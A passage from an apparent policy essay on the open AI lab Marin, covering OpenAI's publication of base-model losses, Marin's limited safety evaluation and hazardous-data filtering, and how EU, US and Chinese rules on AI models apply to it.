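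Supporters also say that closed laboratories already have better methods than Marin, so Marin's publications help followers catch up without moving the frontier. They are probably right. Feuer's own estimate is that Snowball trails even the best open-weight models of its size, and Lambert reports that eight closed models beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on the newest version of the Artificial Analysis index. But the closed models' lead may also come from more compute and private data, and outsiders can't compare the methods themselves.

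Helping followers catch up is reassuring only to people who fear the leaders more. If their main worry is that OpenAI or Anthropic will build something uncontrollable, they have little reason to mind a follower training more efficiently, and they benefit from having some independent researchers. But people who hope that a handful of companies will agree to slow down would prefer that those companies had no followers to compete with them. People can therefore disagree about whether Marin should have published its work even if they agree on everything in it.

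### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, including some it had not released. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use this measure, log-perplexity, to compare their progress and set common safety standards. He acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared measures was more urgent. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, collects the announcement and the reactions.

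A competitor did learn from the figures. Microsoft responded by testing one of its base models, MAI-2, on the same text with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 scored 0.819, which Microsoft described as about the same as the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki said OpenAI's models had begun to produce important new mathematics at about 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

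Microsoft could make the comparison so easily because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. To remove the difference, developers can divide by the length of the text instead:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}} = \frac{200}{0.693 \times 1000} \approx 0.29$$

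for both models. They would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

Measuring loss also leaves out post-training, which Mowshowitz thinks accounts for nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, when its base models' losses barely changed. OpenAI also admits it had little held-out text to test on. But loss reflects efficiency gains, which a count of operations misses. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking for himself, preferred loss to compute for this reason.

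OpenAI disclosed a measurement but not the method behind it. Outsiders learned how fast its models were improving, and competitors could see how they compared, but the disclosure didn't show anyone how to reach a loss of 0.76. This example supports Marin's practice of publishing forecasts and loss curves much more than it supports publishing the recipe. Regulators could similarly use Marin's scaling experiments to estimate how quickly efficiency gains are making their thresholds obsolete.

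On the other hand, anyone with enough chips can check Marin's figures, whereas checking OpenAI's would take models and test text that outsiders don't have. An agreement to slow AI development would need numbers that rivals could verify, though an inspector with private access might verify them without any public release.

### Marin's safety practice

Marin has published a great deal about how it improves its models but very little about how it would keep a dangerous one safe. Its 32B model had no safety tuning or evaluation, and Marin warns on the model's card that models "without safety filtering" can produce harmful content when prompted, and sometimes without being asked. Marin lists web pages sorted by quality and selected Python code among its data sources, but it lists no filter for hazardous knowledge. The 8B model's card contains much the same warning, and Nvidia repeats it in its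 own catalogue.

The newer models don't seem to have changed this. The post-training methods that Feuer describes for Snowball are all meant to improve quality. Marin appears to have no published policy on which test results would lead it to withhold a model.

Other developers do more. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would use it without Meta's safeguards, and recommends that users add their own. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter targeting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's pretraining data cut by a third its models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge.

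Omitting tests for hazardous biology and hacking ability did little harm for Marin's 8B and 32B models, when much stronger models were already available. The reasons for omitting them are weaker for the 535B model, which is meant as a base for agents. The tests would cost very little compared with a training run of this size. Marin could also forecast the scores from its small models, as it does for MMLU, and publish the forecasts before training.

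A policy of withholding dangerous models would be hard for an open lab to carry out. By the time a model finishes training, Marin has published the code, data and logs. If the model turned out to be dangerous and Marin withheld the weights, anyone with a few million dollars of computing could try to reproduce it. Marin would therefore have to decide before the run, based on a forecast, whether to develop the model openly.

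### Which rules apply

The 535B model is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it for other reasons. Inkling would be just above the threshold by the same arithmetic. The EU's guidelines treat models that can generate text as general-purpose if their training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, which the 8B model had already exceeded.

The AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. It exempts models under free and open-source licences if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and the developer doesn't charge for the model. Marin's Apache 2.0 releases seem to meet these conditions. Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Marin could produce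 the summary easily, since it has already published far more. It might also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because the duties cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity and Open Athena is a nonprofit.

American rules barely apply to Marin. California's law would apply only to a training run 40 times larger than Marin's. A federal export control from January 2025 covered weights trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations but excluded weights the developer had published, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule on data centres removed that control.

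The newer federal measures are aimed at the leading closed laboratories:

- In August the White House showed companies a framework for testing models before release. It covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and submission is voluntary, according to people quoted in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The same people said open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.
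- Six companies signed the White House Accord in September, promising internal controls and outside audits. It is also voluntary, and its controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes.
- On 9 October a new federal task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. This could in principle include Marin, though it isn't clear what the legal basis is or which developers it covers.

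The testing framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the choice of models among what remained unclear. It is too early to say that Marin is permanently exempt, but none of these measures restricts the publication of training data or methods.

A Chinese rule could affect Marin's marginal risk more than any of the American ones. On 16 October China proposed adding AI models to its list of controlled exports, and required companies to register certain transfers abroad in the meantime. ChinaTalk says it isn't yet clear what counts as exporting a model. If China stopped its companies from releasing new weights, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those models would gradually fall behind. Marin's weights would then add more to what anyone can download, and its published recipe would be more useful to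 anyone trying to replace the Chinese models.
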